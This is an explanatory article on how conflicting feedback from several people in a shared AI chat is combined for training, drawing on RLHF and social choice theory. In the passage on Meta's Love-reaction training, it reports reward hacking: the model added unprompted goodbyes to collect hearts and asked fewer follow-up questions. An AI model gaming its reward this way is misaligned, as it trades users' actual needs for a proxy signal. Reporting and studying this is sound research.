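# Aggregating conflicting feedback from several participants in one conversation

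## Several people, one assistant and one training signal

When several people share a conversation with an AI assistant, they all read the same replies. Each of them can respond to a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, an emoji, a written correction, or a score if the product asks for one. Developers can use this feedback to further train the language model behind the assistant. Training usually requires one number per reply, or one verdict on which of two replies is better. That number or verdict is the training signal, and it makes the model more or less likely to produce similar replies. If one participant likes a reply and another dislikes it, their opinions have to be reduced to one signal. Often nobody deliberately chooses how to do this, and the training procedure determines the method by default.

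Voting theorists have studied conflicts like this since the eighteenth century. Their field, social choice theory, is the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work that applies it to language models. That work mostly concerns annotators sampled from a large population, each judging replies separately. Participants in a shared conversation, by contrast, read each other's messages, may have authority over one another, and have to accept the same answer.

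### A five-person example

Five colleagues share a conversation with an assistant and ask how to release new software. The assistant drafts three plans, and each colleague rates every plan from 1 (worst) to 7 (best).

| | Plan A: release on Friday | Plan B: release to a few customers on Friday | Plan C: postpone a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Participant 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
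| Participant 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Participant 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Participant 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Three people strongly want A. The other two rank B first and A last. C is nobody's first choice, and everyone rates B at least 4. Reasonable rules give different winners from these fifteen ratings because they are based on different views of what should matter: how many people put a plan first, how strongly they feel, how a plan compares with each rival, or how badly the least satisfied person fares.

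### From feedback to a changed model

The best-known way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge replies, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those judgments as scores, and the developer then trains the assistant to produce replies that score highly.

In the first stage, an annotator typically sees a prompt and two candidate replies and picks the better one. The prompt can be a single question or the whole history of a conversation, so annotators can use the same procedure for a group discussion. When annotators rank several replies at once, developers often break the ranking into pairs. Participant 1's row in the table would become three comparisons: A over B, A over C, and B over C. These comparisons don't record the sizes of the ratings, so a 7 against a 4 is treated the same as a 5 against a 4.

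The second stage needs a link between scores and choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(y) for the score that the reward model gives to reply y, and d for the gap between two scores, r(y) − r(y′). The chance that a person prefers y to y′ is then

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If one reply scores 2 and another scores 1, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that the first reply wins 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give about 73%.

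In training, the developer already has the choices and uses this formula to find the scores that make them most probable. Each recorded comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is now the winner's score minus the loser's, and training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty. When the two scores differ by 1, a comparison that agrees with them adds about 0.31 and one that contradicts them adds about 1.31.

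If two participants judge the same pair of replies in opposite ways, keeping the score gap at 1 gives a total loss of 1.63, while setting the scores equal gives 1.39, the lowest possible total. The reward model therefore scores the replies equally, just as it would if both participants had found them equally good, even when both have strong preferences.

In the third stage, the developer trains the assistant itself to maximise its average score minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. A setting called β controls how strongly training favours higher-scoring replies. In an idealised case that Halpern and colleagues work through, training multiplies the odds of one reply against another by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between their scores. With a modest gap of 0.4, the odds of the better-scoring reply rise by a factor of about 1.5 when β is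 1 and about 55 when β is 10. A small error in how the reward model combined people's opinions can therefore cause a large change in what the assistant writes.

The score depends on two things, the conversation and the reply. It has no place for the person who judged. Halpern and colleagues point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and treats a conflict between them as noise around one correct answer. That is a fair description when people are checking a sum and one of them slips. It fits the release plans badly, since participant 4 has not misread plan A. (What this procedure does with a whole set of conflicting comparisons has an exact description in voting theory: under ideal conditions it ranks replies by their Borda scores, that is, by how often people prefer each reply to an alternative.)

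### One "user" role for everybody

Information about who said what can be lost even earlier, in the format of the conversation. Software divides the text a chat model receives into turns and gives each turn a role, usually system for the developer's instructions, user for the human and assistant for the model. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out three possible templates.

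| Template | Roles | Where two people's messages go |
|---|---|---|
| Single-user | system, user, assistant | There is room for one person only |
| Multi-user, serialised | system, user, assistant | Both messages sit inside one user turn, each with its writer's name as text |
| Multi-user, native | system, user A, user B, assistant | Each person has a separate role |

The third template would itself keep participants separate. None of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues evaluated offered it, so they had to use the second and write the names into the text. They tried a phrase with "says", a name followed by a colon, and explicit tags. With all three, the model must infer from the text that participant 4 and participant 1 are different people with different wishes. In principle, a participant could also type a colleague's name into their own message, and the model could not detect this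 from the role.

Yang and colleagues describe models trained on conversations with a single principal, meaning one person whose goals the assistant is there to serve. Any other people in those conversations mostly supply information for that person's request. A model may therefore treat a group of five people as one confused user. When the team tested 26 models on conflicting instructions from several users, many struggled to prioritize them consistently.

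None of the three templates has a slot for ratings such as a thumbs-down, so the product has to store them in a separate record. What a trainer can do with them later depends on whether that record identifies the rater.

### Group products and what their makers state about training

Several large developers have put an assistant into group conversations, although the list changed during 2026. OpenAI began a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan in November 2025 and announced a worldwide expansion a week later. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes invitations for up to twenty people and an assistant that decides from the conversation when to answer or stay quiet. ChatGPT could also react to members' messages with emojis. OpenAI has since withdrawn the feature. According to *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group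 since July 9, 2026. Existing groups are read-only in the UK, and members elsewhere can keep writing while messaging stays enabled. Neither text states whether OpenAI trains on group members' ratings or reactions.

OpenAI's general policy is more definite. Under *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a person who has opted out of training can still click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, counted at least two major providers at which one click overrides an opt-out for a whole conversation. If such a rule were applied as written to a group, one member's click would let the provider train on everything the others wrote, even if they had opted out. OpenAI's two texts on group chats do not address that case.

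Anthropic's current group product is Claude Tag, which works inside Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag*, it is available only on the company's Team and Enterprise plans, and by default anyone in the paired workspace can give it a task in a channel. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* explains that anyone in the channel can also redirect a running task by replying in its thread, whoever started it. Emoji reactions can reach Claude too, and Anthropic's *Data lifecycle* counts those that do as activity, which affects when an inactive session becomes due for deletion. Anthropic does not mention training there. For the earlier Claude app for Slack, Anthropic's *Claude and Slack, better together* states that the company does not train models on those conversations.

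Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes how the company handles thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in general. Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, removes the link between the feedback and the user's ID before using it, and may train on it. Removing the link protects the person who clicked, but it would also make group feedback harder to use well. A trainer who receives three thumbs-down from one conversation, with no identities attached, cannot tell whether three participants were unhappy or one participant disliked three replies. The trainer also cannot match a click to the messages in which that person explained the objection.

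Microsoft offers Copilot in public preview as a member of group chats in Teams, its workplace chat program. Copilot bases each answer on the files and messages that the person asking can access, so it can draw on different material when two colleagues ask the same question. Microsoft invites users to rate Copilot's messages with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and states that feedback on bad answers helps Copilot improve. This need not involve training the underlying model. In an older text on Copilot for workplaces, Microsoft stated that it may use customers' feedback to improve the product but does not train the foundation models on it.

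The Decoder's *Microsoft Copilot introduces a group chat feature* reported that the consumer version of Copilot allows shared sessions for up to 32 people. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024), written before that feature existed, gave "an aggregated set of thumbs up/thumbs down selections" as an example of what the company's models can learn from. It did not explain how Microsoft would combine conflicting ratings.

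Meta has offered its assistant in group chats on WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023, amended November 2025) states that the company may train its AIs on messages that people choose to share with its AI features. It does not specify whether Meta may also train on reactions to the assistant's replies. An earlier version adds that someone in the group has to bring the assistant in, because Meta cannot. The feature's current status is uncertain. *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (The News International, 2026) reported complaints from September that tagging the assistant in WhatsApp groups no longer worked, but WhatsApp had not confirmed any change.

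OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do not say, in describing their group products, how they handle opposite ratings of the same reply from two members. They may have an internal rule. An outsider cannot tell whether the five colleagues' ratings would be counted separately, merged into one unclear rating or ignored.

### Three questions behind the same click

Aggregation is hard partly because people expect one piece of feedback to serve several purposes. Participant 5 gives plan A a 2. The assistant could use that rating to decide what to post next or to remember something about this team, and its developer could use it to change how the model behaves for everyone. The right way to combine the participants' ratings may differ for each of these uses.

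The assistant can choose a reply for this group without any training. It has three drafts and must recommend one to the five people in the conversation, who have to live with the result and can object a minute later. Yang and colleagues write this kind of decision as a formula. Each user has their own measure of how good an action is, and the assistant picks the action with the highest weighted total of these measures, within fixed limits on authority and privacy. The formula doesn't determine the weights, so someone has to supply them.

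The assistant stores what it learns about this group in memory. Anthropic's Claude Tag keeps notes for the team but not for individuals, and anyone in the channel can save, read and correct them. Participant 1 could record that the team releases on Fridays, and participant 4 could change the note an hour later. Since there is no voting rule, the most recent edit stands. OpenAI avoided this problem by having ChatGPT create no memories from group chats, but this means ChatGPT starts afresh with every new group.

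RLHF determines what to teach a model that everyone uses, and most of the people affected are absent from the conversation. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalize from its data to replies nobody rated, prompts nobody tested and people nobody asked. Posting plan A because three of five colleagues want it is defensible, but it is much harder to defend using the same 3–2 split to train a model to favour full Friday releases for every team in the world. These five people know their own software and customers, and their preference may hold for no one else.

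The reverse can also happen. Suppose only participant 5 notices that all three plans give the wrong date for Friday, and corrects it. The correction counts as one vote in five on the reply, but the model could learn more from it than from all fifteen ratings, because a wrong date is wrong for every user.

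## What ratings, reactions and corrections tell a trainer

A low rating and a corrected date are different kinds of evidence, so a trainer has to work out what each piece of feedback means before combining any of it. The trainer needs to identify its direction (whether the person approves or disapproves), its strength (how much they care) and its object (what they are judging, which could be the whole reply, one sentence of it or something another participant wrote).

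| Feedback | Direction | Strength | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 7 | Clear, except near the middle | Partly visible | Usually the whole reply |
| Thumbs up or down | Clear | Hidden | Usually the whole reply, sometimes the whole conversation |
| Emoji | Often a guess | Mostly hidden | The reply or another participant |
| Written correction | Usually negative | Sometimes clear from the wording | Often a specific part of the reply |
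| Silence | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A scale best shows how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Participant 4 scored plan C one point below plan B, and plan A two points below plan C. A ranking would lose those distances. Whether one person's 5 means as much as another's is a separate problem for whoever combines the ratings. But people don't necessarily like scales. In the user tests behind *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants mostly preferred thumbs up or down to the alternatives. A five-star scale seemed unclear in scope, and one person complained of "too many shades of gray".

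Thumbs ratings are quick to give and clearly positive or negative, but a thumbs-down for a clumsy sentence looks the same as one for a plan that would delete customers' data. Thumbs may also miss some of the worst replies. In the same tests, some participants dealing with a potentially harmful reply or a technical fault at first skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report the problem.

Emoji are harder to interpret. CaringBridge, a website where people post updates during a health crisis, lets readers react with a Heart or a Prayer symbol. Respondents in *"Thoughts & Prayers" or ":Heart Reaction: & :Prayer Reaction:"* (2023) disagreed about whether the Prayer symbol meant a prayer, thanks, "namaste" or a high five. *One Click, Many Meanings*, based on focus groups and interviews about likes and similar clicks, reports that people sometimes use them ironically, and that a click may reveal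 as much about a relationship as about the post. *Please Like This Paper* (2021), a philosophical analysis, treats a like mainly as a sign that the reader has taken the message in, similar to a nod.

Suppose participant 1 suggests a Friday release, the assistant writes it up as plan A, and participant 2 adds a heart to the assistant's message. The heart could show approval of the plan or the write-up, or thank participant 1. A trainer who reuses methods from one-to-one chats, where there is no colleague to thank, would give the assistant all the credit.

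### Silence and the emoji version of the example

Most replies get no reaction. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, who produced about 36,000 turns over nine weeks and gave thumbs ratings on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. The few who rate may be unusual. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude, cautions that users choose whether to rate and that the conversations they rate may differ from typical ones.

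This kind of selection can badly distort an average. In the simulation in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), 62.5% of replies are good, and dissatisfied users can be up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. At that upper limit, if 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users clicked, a thousand replies would bring about 6 thumbs up and 38 thumbs down. The trainer would see 14% approval, although 62.5% of users were satisfied.

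With only five people, how a trainer counts a missing reaction can decide which plan wins. Suppose each colleague gives a thumbs-up to any plan they would rate 5 or more, a thumbs-down to any plan they would rate 3 or less, and no reaction to a plan they would rate 4.

| | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | No reaction | Up minus down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: Friday | 3 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Plan B: a few customers | 2 | 0 | 3 | +2 |
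| Plan C: postpone | 0 | 3 | 2 | −3 |

A wins 3 to 2 if the trainer counts only thumbs up, but B wins +2 to +1 if the trainer subtracts thumbs down.

These two methods differ only in how they score silence. If a thumbs-up is worth 1, a thumbs-down 0 and no reaction s, with s between 0 and 1, Plan A scores 3 whatever s is, because everybody reacted to it. Plan B scores 2 + 3s, so it beats A when s is above 1/3. Counting only thumbs-up sets s at 0, which treats silence the same as a thumbs-down. Subtracting thumbs-down from thumbs-up is equivalent to setting s at 1/2, and B then wins by 3.5 to 3.

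In this example 1/2 is the sensible value, since each silence stands for a 4, the midpoint of the scale. A real trainer sees only that a click is missing, not the rating behind it. If participant 5 is in a meeting and reacts to nothing, A has three thumbs up and one down, B has a single thumbs-up, and A wins by either method. Participant 5's silence doesn't reflect an opinion about any plan, and a trainer who reads it as neutral picks a different plan from the one the full group's reactions would have picked. A record of who had opened the message would help to distinguish neutral participants from absent ones. The result also depends on how high participants must rate a plan before they give it a thumbs-up. If participants 1, 2 and 3 thought a 4 deserved one, B would have five.

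### Meta's training on Love reactions

Meta has trained a model on user reactions and tested the result on live users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the Love reaction, a heart that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back. When the share of a new user's first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up.

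The team built a million training examples. Each contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if it didn't. Replies with hearts made up 10% of the examples, about a hundred times their natural share. The team trained a reward model on these examples to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. In the terms of the release plans, this labelling sets s to 0, because a reply that satisfied its reader but got no heart has the same label as one the reader hated.

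Ordinary RLHF uses comparisons between two replies, whereas a heart reaction applies to a single reply. To measure the effect of losing the comparison, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, removed one reply from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest. It was about 3% less accurate at picking the better reply than a model trained on intact pairs. Losing the comparison therefore does fairly little harm, at least when the labels are accurate.

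They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, each with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward. Only the weight on the heart reward varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
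| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% is a relative increase. The share of replies with a heart rose from about 0.100% to 0.128%, or 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Safety also got slightly worse, though it was no worse at the higher heart weight than at the lower one.

The goodbyes came from the training data, because users tend to add a heart when a conversation is ending. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest heart weight learned to produce endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when the conversation was not ending. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward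 hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way the developer did not intend.

Even without such tricks, heart reactions measured only a narrow kind of quality. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. A group planning a software release would probably care more about accuracy than warmth.

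Han et al. label each reply by whether it got a heart, without recording how many hearts it got or who gave them. They don't discuss group chats, but if the five colleagues used hearts in place of thumbs up, plans A and B would both get a 1, and the two objections to A would not be recorded.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper from Meta researchers, reports related problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the final, concrete answer. A reward model trained on these ratings favoured long answers over clarifying questions, even though a good question may have made the answer possible. It also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. The researchers judged such models unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and used them instead as an extra score for ranking candidate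 replies.

### Correcting a fact and stating a wish

A trainer can learn what to change from a written correction. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes that a user who steps in after a reply is, on average, trying to get a more satisfying one. It allows for exceptions, since a follow-up may simply move on to the next part of the task, as when a user writes "Now write the announcement" after receiving a plan.

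Real corrections also mix factual fixes with wishes. For example, Participant 5 might write, "Friday is 12 June, not 11 June, and I'd like a rollback plan."

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on this distinction. A language model splits the user's message into separate points and compares each with the original task. A point is a Fix if every fully acceptable answer would have to satisfy it, and a Spec if it only narrows the choice among acceptable answers. Anything unclear, unrelated or in conflict with the task is Null. In the paper's example, a factual correction and a length limit are Fixes, a wish for a kitchen analogy is a Spec, and an unrelated request for a poem is Null.

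Fixes change the model's default behaviour. Specs train a second component to decide, from a new task and the model's first answer, whether a refinement applies and is still missing. Null points add no training signal. Participant 5's date would therefore apply to everyone, while the rollback plan would be added again only where it seemed to fit.

The sorting depends on knowing what the task was, and a group can disagree about that. Participant 4 may believe that any acceptable plan must protect existing customers, which would make this a Fix. Participant 1, who also asked for the plans, may see it as an optional extra. Li and colleagues' method starts from a single task and a single user turn, so it cannot settle this disagreement.

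Much feedback is personal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. They used a model to judge which complaints from real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it accepted 47.9% of them. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of 165 verdicts. If the 47.9% figure is typical, a trainer who applied every complaint to every user would be wrong about half the time.

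When participants disagree about a fact, the assistant should check it. Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 insist that Friday is 11 June and participant 5 replies that it is the 12th. A majority vote would give the wrong date and an average would give no date, but the assistant can find the right one in a calendar. When nobody can look up a fact, votes still provide some evidence. If five people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 68% of the time. This reasoning doesn't apply to wishes, because they have no correct answer.

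Conflicting ratings can also come from a factual dispute. Participant 1 may give plan A a 7 because they believe the payment tests passed, while participant 4 may give it a 2 because they believe the tests failed. The average, 4.5, fits neither case. If the tests passed, participant 4 might raise their score, and if they failed, participant 1 might lower theirs. A trainer who averages the ratings without checking the test results keeps an error that checking would have removed. If the assistant can't check the results, it would be safer to record both claims and leave them out of training.

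### Whether comments in conversations improve a model

If written comments are this informative, a developer could train on old conversations without asking anyone for ratings. Researchers disagree about how well this works and how much feedback those conversations contain.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read multi-turn conversations from a public collection. Of the 223 left after filtering, 77 contained feedback. Of the 101 instances of feedback, 37 were repeated or reworded requests and only 9 were praise. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a much lower figure, 3.89% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, and note that many of the comments were as vague as "wrong". Some of the gap probably comes from what each team counted, since reworded requests are easy to miss and the first team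 excluded single-turn conversations. Interface design also affects how much feedback people give. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, 20 people gave more and better feedback in a chat interface with feedback tools than in ordinary ChatGPT.

The results that cast the most doubt on the training value of user feedback come from Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They took replies that users had complained about and used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new ones, either with the user's complaint in view or from scratch. They trained two smaller models on the new replies. The table gives the scores for one of them, Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations from the WildChat collection.

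| Training data | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Replies written from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Replies written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The complaints helped on short questions and hurt on hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely. They also found that, in one of their two collections, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get round the model's safety rules, and the users were praising it for giving in.

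Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) got better results with a different method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. They show the model its earlier reply together with the user's next message, then calculate how likely the model would have been to write each word of that reply if it had seen the message first. Words that become less likely count as mistakes, and training makes them rarer. If a user asks for a plain yes or no and complains about getting a full sentence, training penalizes the surplus words. No one has to label the complaint as positive or negative.

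The team trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmark scores. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, it rose from 49.3 to 51.9. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The other two models changed little on most tests.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies underrated feedback because AI judges failed to notice the repairs it led to. They planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with and without feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. On complaints from real conversations, the share fixed rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. The team then took the real cases in which only the revision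 made with feedback had solved the problem, and had an AI judge choose the better revision. The judge chose the one made with feedback in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

An AI judge also scored both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, so this could explain part of their result, but not all of it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how well a model revises one answer, which is easier than learning something lasting. Their automatic measure of success agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors but poorly on the real conversations (kappa values of 0.81 and 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). There is strong evidence that feedback helps a model repair its current answer, but the evidence that it helps in training depends much more on the method and on who scores the outcome.

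These methods also treat the next user message as a judgment of the last reply. In a shared conversation, that message comes from whoever replies first. Participant 1 could write "Great, let's do A" while participant 4 was still writing an objection, and the method would record approval.

### Reactions that everyone can see

Participants in a group chat can often see how the others have reacted. In Slack, anyone can hover over a reaction to see who added it, according to Slack's *Use emoji and reactions*. Signal's *Message Reactions* states that everyone in the chat sees reactions below the message. Later reactions may therefore partly echo earlier ones, an effect known as herding.

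*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports the classic experiment on how earlier votes influence later ones. It took place on a news site where readers voted comments up or down. Over five months, according to MIT News, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with one artificial up-vote, one artificial down-vote or no change. Random assignment matters because good comments attract up-votes anyway, so a run of up-votes alone doesn't show that earlier votes influenced later ones.

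One fake up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote up and raised the final rating by 25% on average. Fake down-votes drew more down-votes, but also more up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting an unfair score. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that the net effect of fake down-votes was slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Part of the increase came from more people voting. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the team followed the same users over time and found that the fake votes also changed how people voted. Comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed positive herding, while those on IT, economics and general news did not.

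Those voters were mostly reacting to a number on a public website. Five colleagues see names, possibly including a manager's, so the pressure could be stronger. They also know more about the release than a passing reader knows about a news comment, which could make them harder to sway. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

A little deference would be enough to change the result for the release plans. Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 react first, and participants 4 and 5 see three thumbs up on plan A. They still give plan B a thumbs-up, but they don't give A a thumbs-down because they don't want to spoil the mood. Plan A now has +3 and plan B +2, so A wins even if the trainer subtracts thumbs down, although neither participant changed their mind or tried to manipulate the result. A product could avoid this by hiding reactions until everyone has had a chance to respond, but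 participants would then lose the quick view of each other's opinions that makes reactions useful in a group. A less intrusive option is to store the time of each reaction, so that a trainer can at least tell which ones came before anyone else had clicked.

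## Rules for combining ratings and rankings

Rules for combining several people's opinions use either the numbers people give (rating rules) or only the order in which each person puts the options (ranking rules). Neither kind gives a single answer for the five colleagues. If everyone rates honestly, A wins by the mean and B by the minimum under rating rules, and A wins by majority vote and B by the Borda count under ranking rules.

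### Rules that use the size of the ratings

Economists use the word utility for a number that measures how good an outcome is for one person. A social welfare function is a formula that combines several people's utilities into one measure of how well the group does. The option with the highest value wins. In the example, the ratings from 1 to 7 serve as utilities.

The simplest such formula is the mean. Plan A averages 5.0, plan B 4.6 and plan C 2.2, so A wins. Under A, participants 1, 2 and 3 each get three more points than under B, nine in all, while participant 4 gets three fewer and participant 5 four fewer, seven in all. The mean favours the plan with the largest total benefit, regardless of who receives it. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the economist Sen (1999) objects to ignoring how benefits are distributed. If a handicap leaves someone with less enjoyment from any given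 income, a policy that maximised total utility would also give that person a smaller share of the money, because the money would add more to the total elsewhere.

The minimum rule scores each plan by its lowest rating, which is 2 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, so B wins. This rule protects the worst-off participant but ignores everyone else's ratings. If participant 1 had given B a 1 and all other ratings had stayed the same, A would have won.

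Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, use a formula that has the mean and the minimum as its two extremes. The team, most of them at DeepMind, trained a model to write statements that a small group could agree on, and needed a way to score each statement for the whole group. Their formula, the isoelastic family, has one setting, α, which expresses how much the group dislikes inequality. For n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, it is

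W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, W is the mean. When α is 1, the last exponent would require dividing by zero, so W is defined instead as the nth root of the product. As α grows without limit, W approaches the minimum. Bakker and colleagues note that every social welfare function meeting six desirable conditions belongs to this family.

With α = 0.5, the rule averages the square roots of the ratings and squares that average. Plan A's roots are 2.646 three times and 1.414 twice. They average 2.153, which squares to 4.64. Plan B gets 4.57, so A still wins, but by less than before.

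| α | Plan A | Plan B | Winner | Value of a small gain for someone at 2, relative to someone at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 5.00 | 4.60 | A | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.64 | 4.57 | A | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 4.56 | 4.56 | B, by a hair | 2.1 |
| 1 (product) | 4.24 | 4.54 | B | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 4.48 | B | 12.3 |
| No limit (minimum) | 2.00 | 4.00 | B | No limit |

At α = 1, it is simpler to compare the products themselves, which are 1,920 for B and 1,372 for A. Plan C never wins because everyone rates it below B.

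The last column is 3.5^α, since 7 is 3.5 times 2. It lets a person choose α without algebra, by deciding how much more a small improvement should count when it goes to someone who is unhappy with the plan. In this example, the winner changes once that improvement counts about twice as much.

The settings between the two extremes, such as the product, can pick a different winner when the scale starts at a different number. If the scale ran from 4 to 10 instead of 1 to 7, every rating would go up by 3. The mean and the minimum would keep the same winners, but A would now win by the product, 25,000 to 24,696. On a scale starting at 0, a single 0 would give a plan a product of 0 however much everyone else liked it. Using the product therefore requires a zero that means the same thing for every participant, such as "no benefit at all", and the bottom of a rating scale doesn't provide one.

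### Rules that use only the order

The fifteen ratings give two different rankings. Three people rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third.

Majority comparison takes the plans two at a time. A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. Since A beats both rivals, it is the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed majority voting in 1785. This rule protects the majority, but it would give the same result whether participants 4 and 5 mildly disliked A or thought it would ruin the company.

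The Borda count gives each plan 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. Each of the five people compares a plan with the other two, which makes ten comparisons per plan, so dividing a plan's points by ten gives the share of comparisons it wins. These shares, the Borda scores, are 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C. The count is named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, although the writer Ramon Lull had proposed it in the 13th century.

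The mean and the Borda count both add up points, yet they disagree here. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) explains the Borda count as the estimate of someone who wants to maximise total utility but knows only the rankings. To that person, any step down a ranking is as likely as any other to be the larger one, so every step counts as 1. In the example, however, each step down is worth three rating points for participants 1, 2 and 3, but only 1.75 on average for participants 4 and 5. The Borda count therefore exaggerates what the minority would lose under A by enough to change the winner.

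Borda rewards broad acceptability. According to Halpern and colleagues, it favours a response that holds up against many alternatives over one with a narrower majority behind it. They also report the classic complaint that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Both descriptions fit plan B, which may be a sensible compromise or may be the plan that three of the five participants rate at the midpoint and would not have chosen.

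The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are on the list. If the assistant had drafted only A and B, A would have won by 3 to 2. Suppose it then adds a reworded copy of B, and everyone ranks the copy just below the original. Participants 1, 2 and 3 now each give A 2 points and B 1, while participants 4 and 5 each give B 2 and A 0. B wins by 7 to 6, although nobody has learned anything new about either plan. A human committee rarely faces several near-copies of one proposal, but a language model produces them easily.

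### The Schulze method when majorities form a cycle

Condorcet discovered a more basic problem with majority comparison, which is that the majorities can form a cycle. For example, suppose seven people are choosing between the same three plans. Three rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. Every plan loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner.

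*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes a way to choose in such cases, which Schulze first proposed in 1997. The method uses chains of options in which each option beats the next. A chain's strength is the number of votes behind its weakest victory. For example, B does not beat A directly, but B beats C with 5 votes and C beats A with 4, so the chain from B to A has strength 4. For each pair of options, the method compares the strongest chains in each direction.

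| Pair | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain back | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B: 5 | B beats C beats A: 4 | A |
| A and C | A beats B beats C: 5 | C beats A: 4 | A |
| B and C | B beats C: 5 | C beats A beats B: 4 | B |

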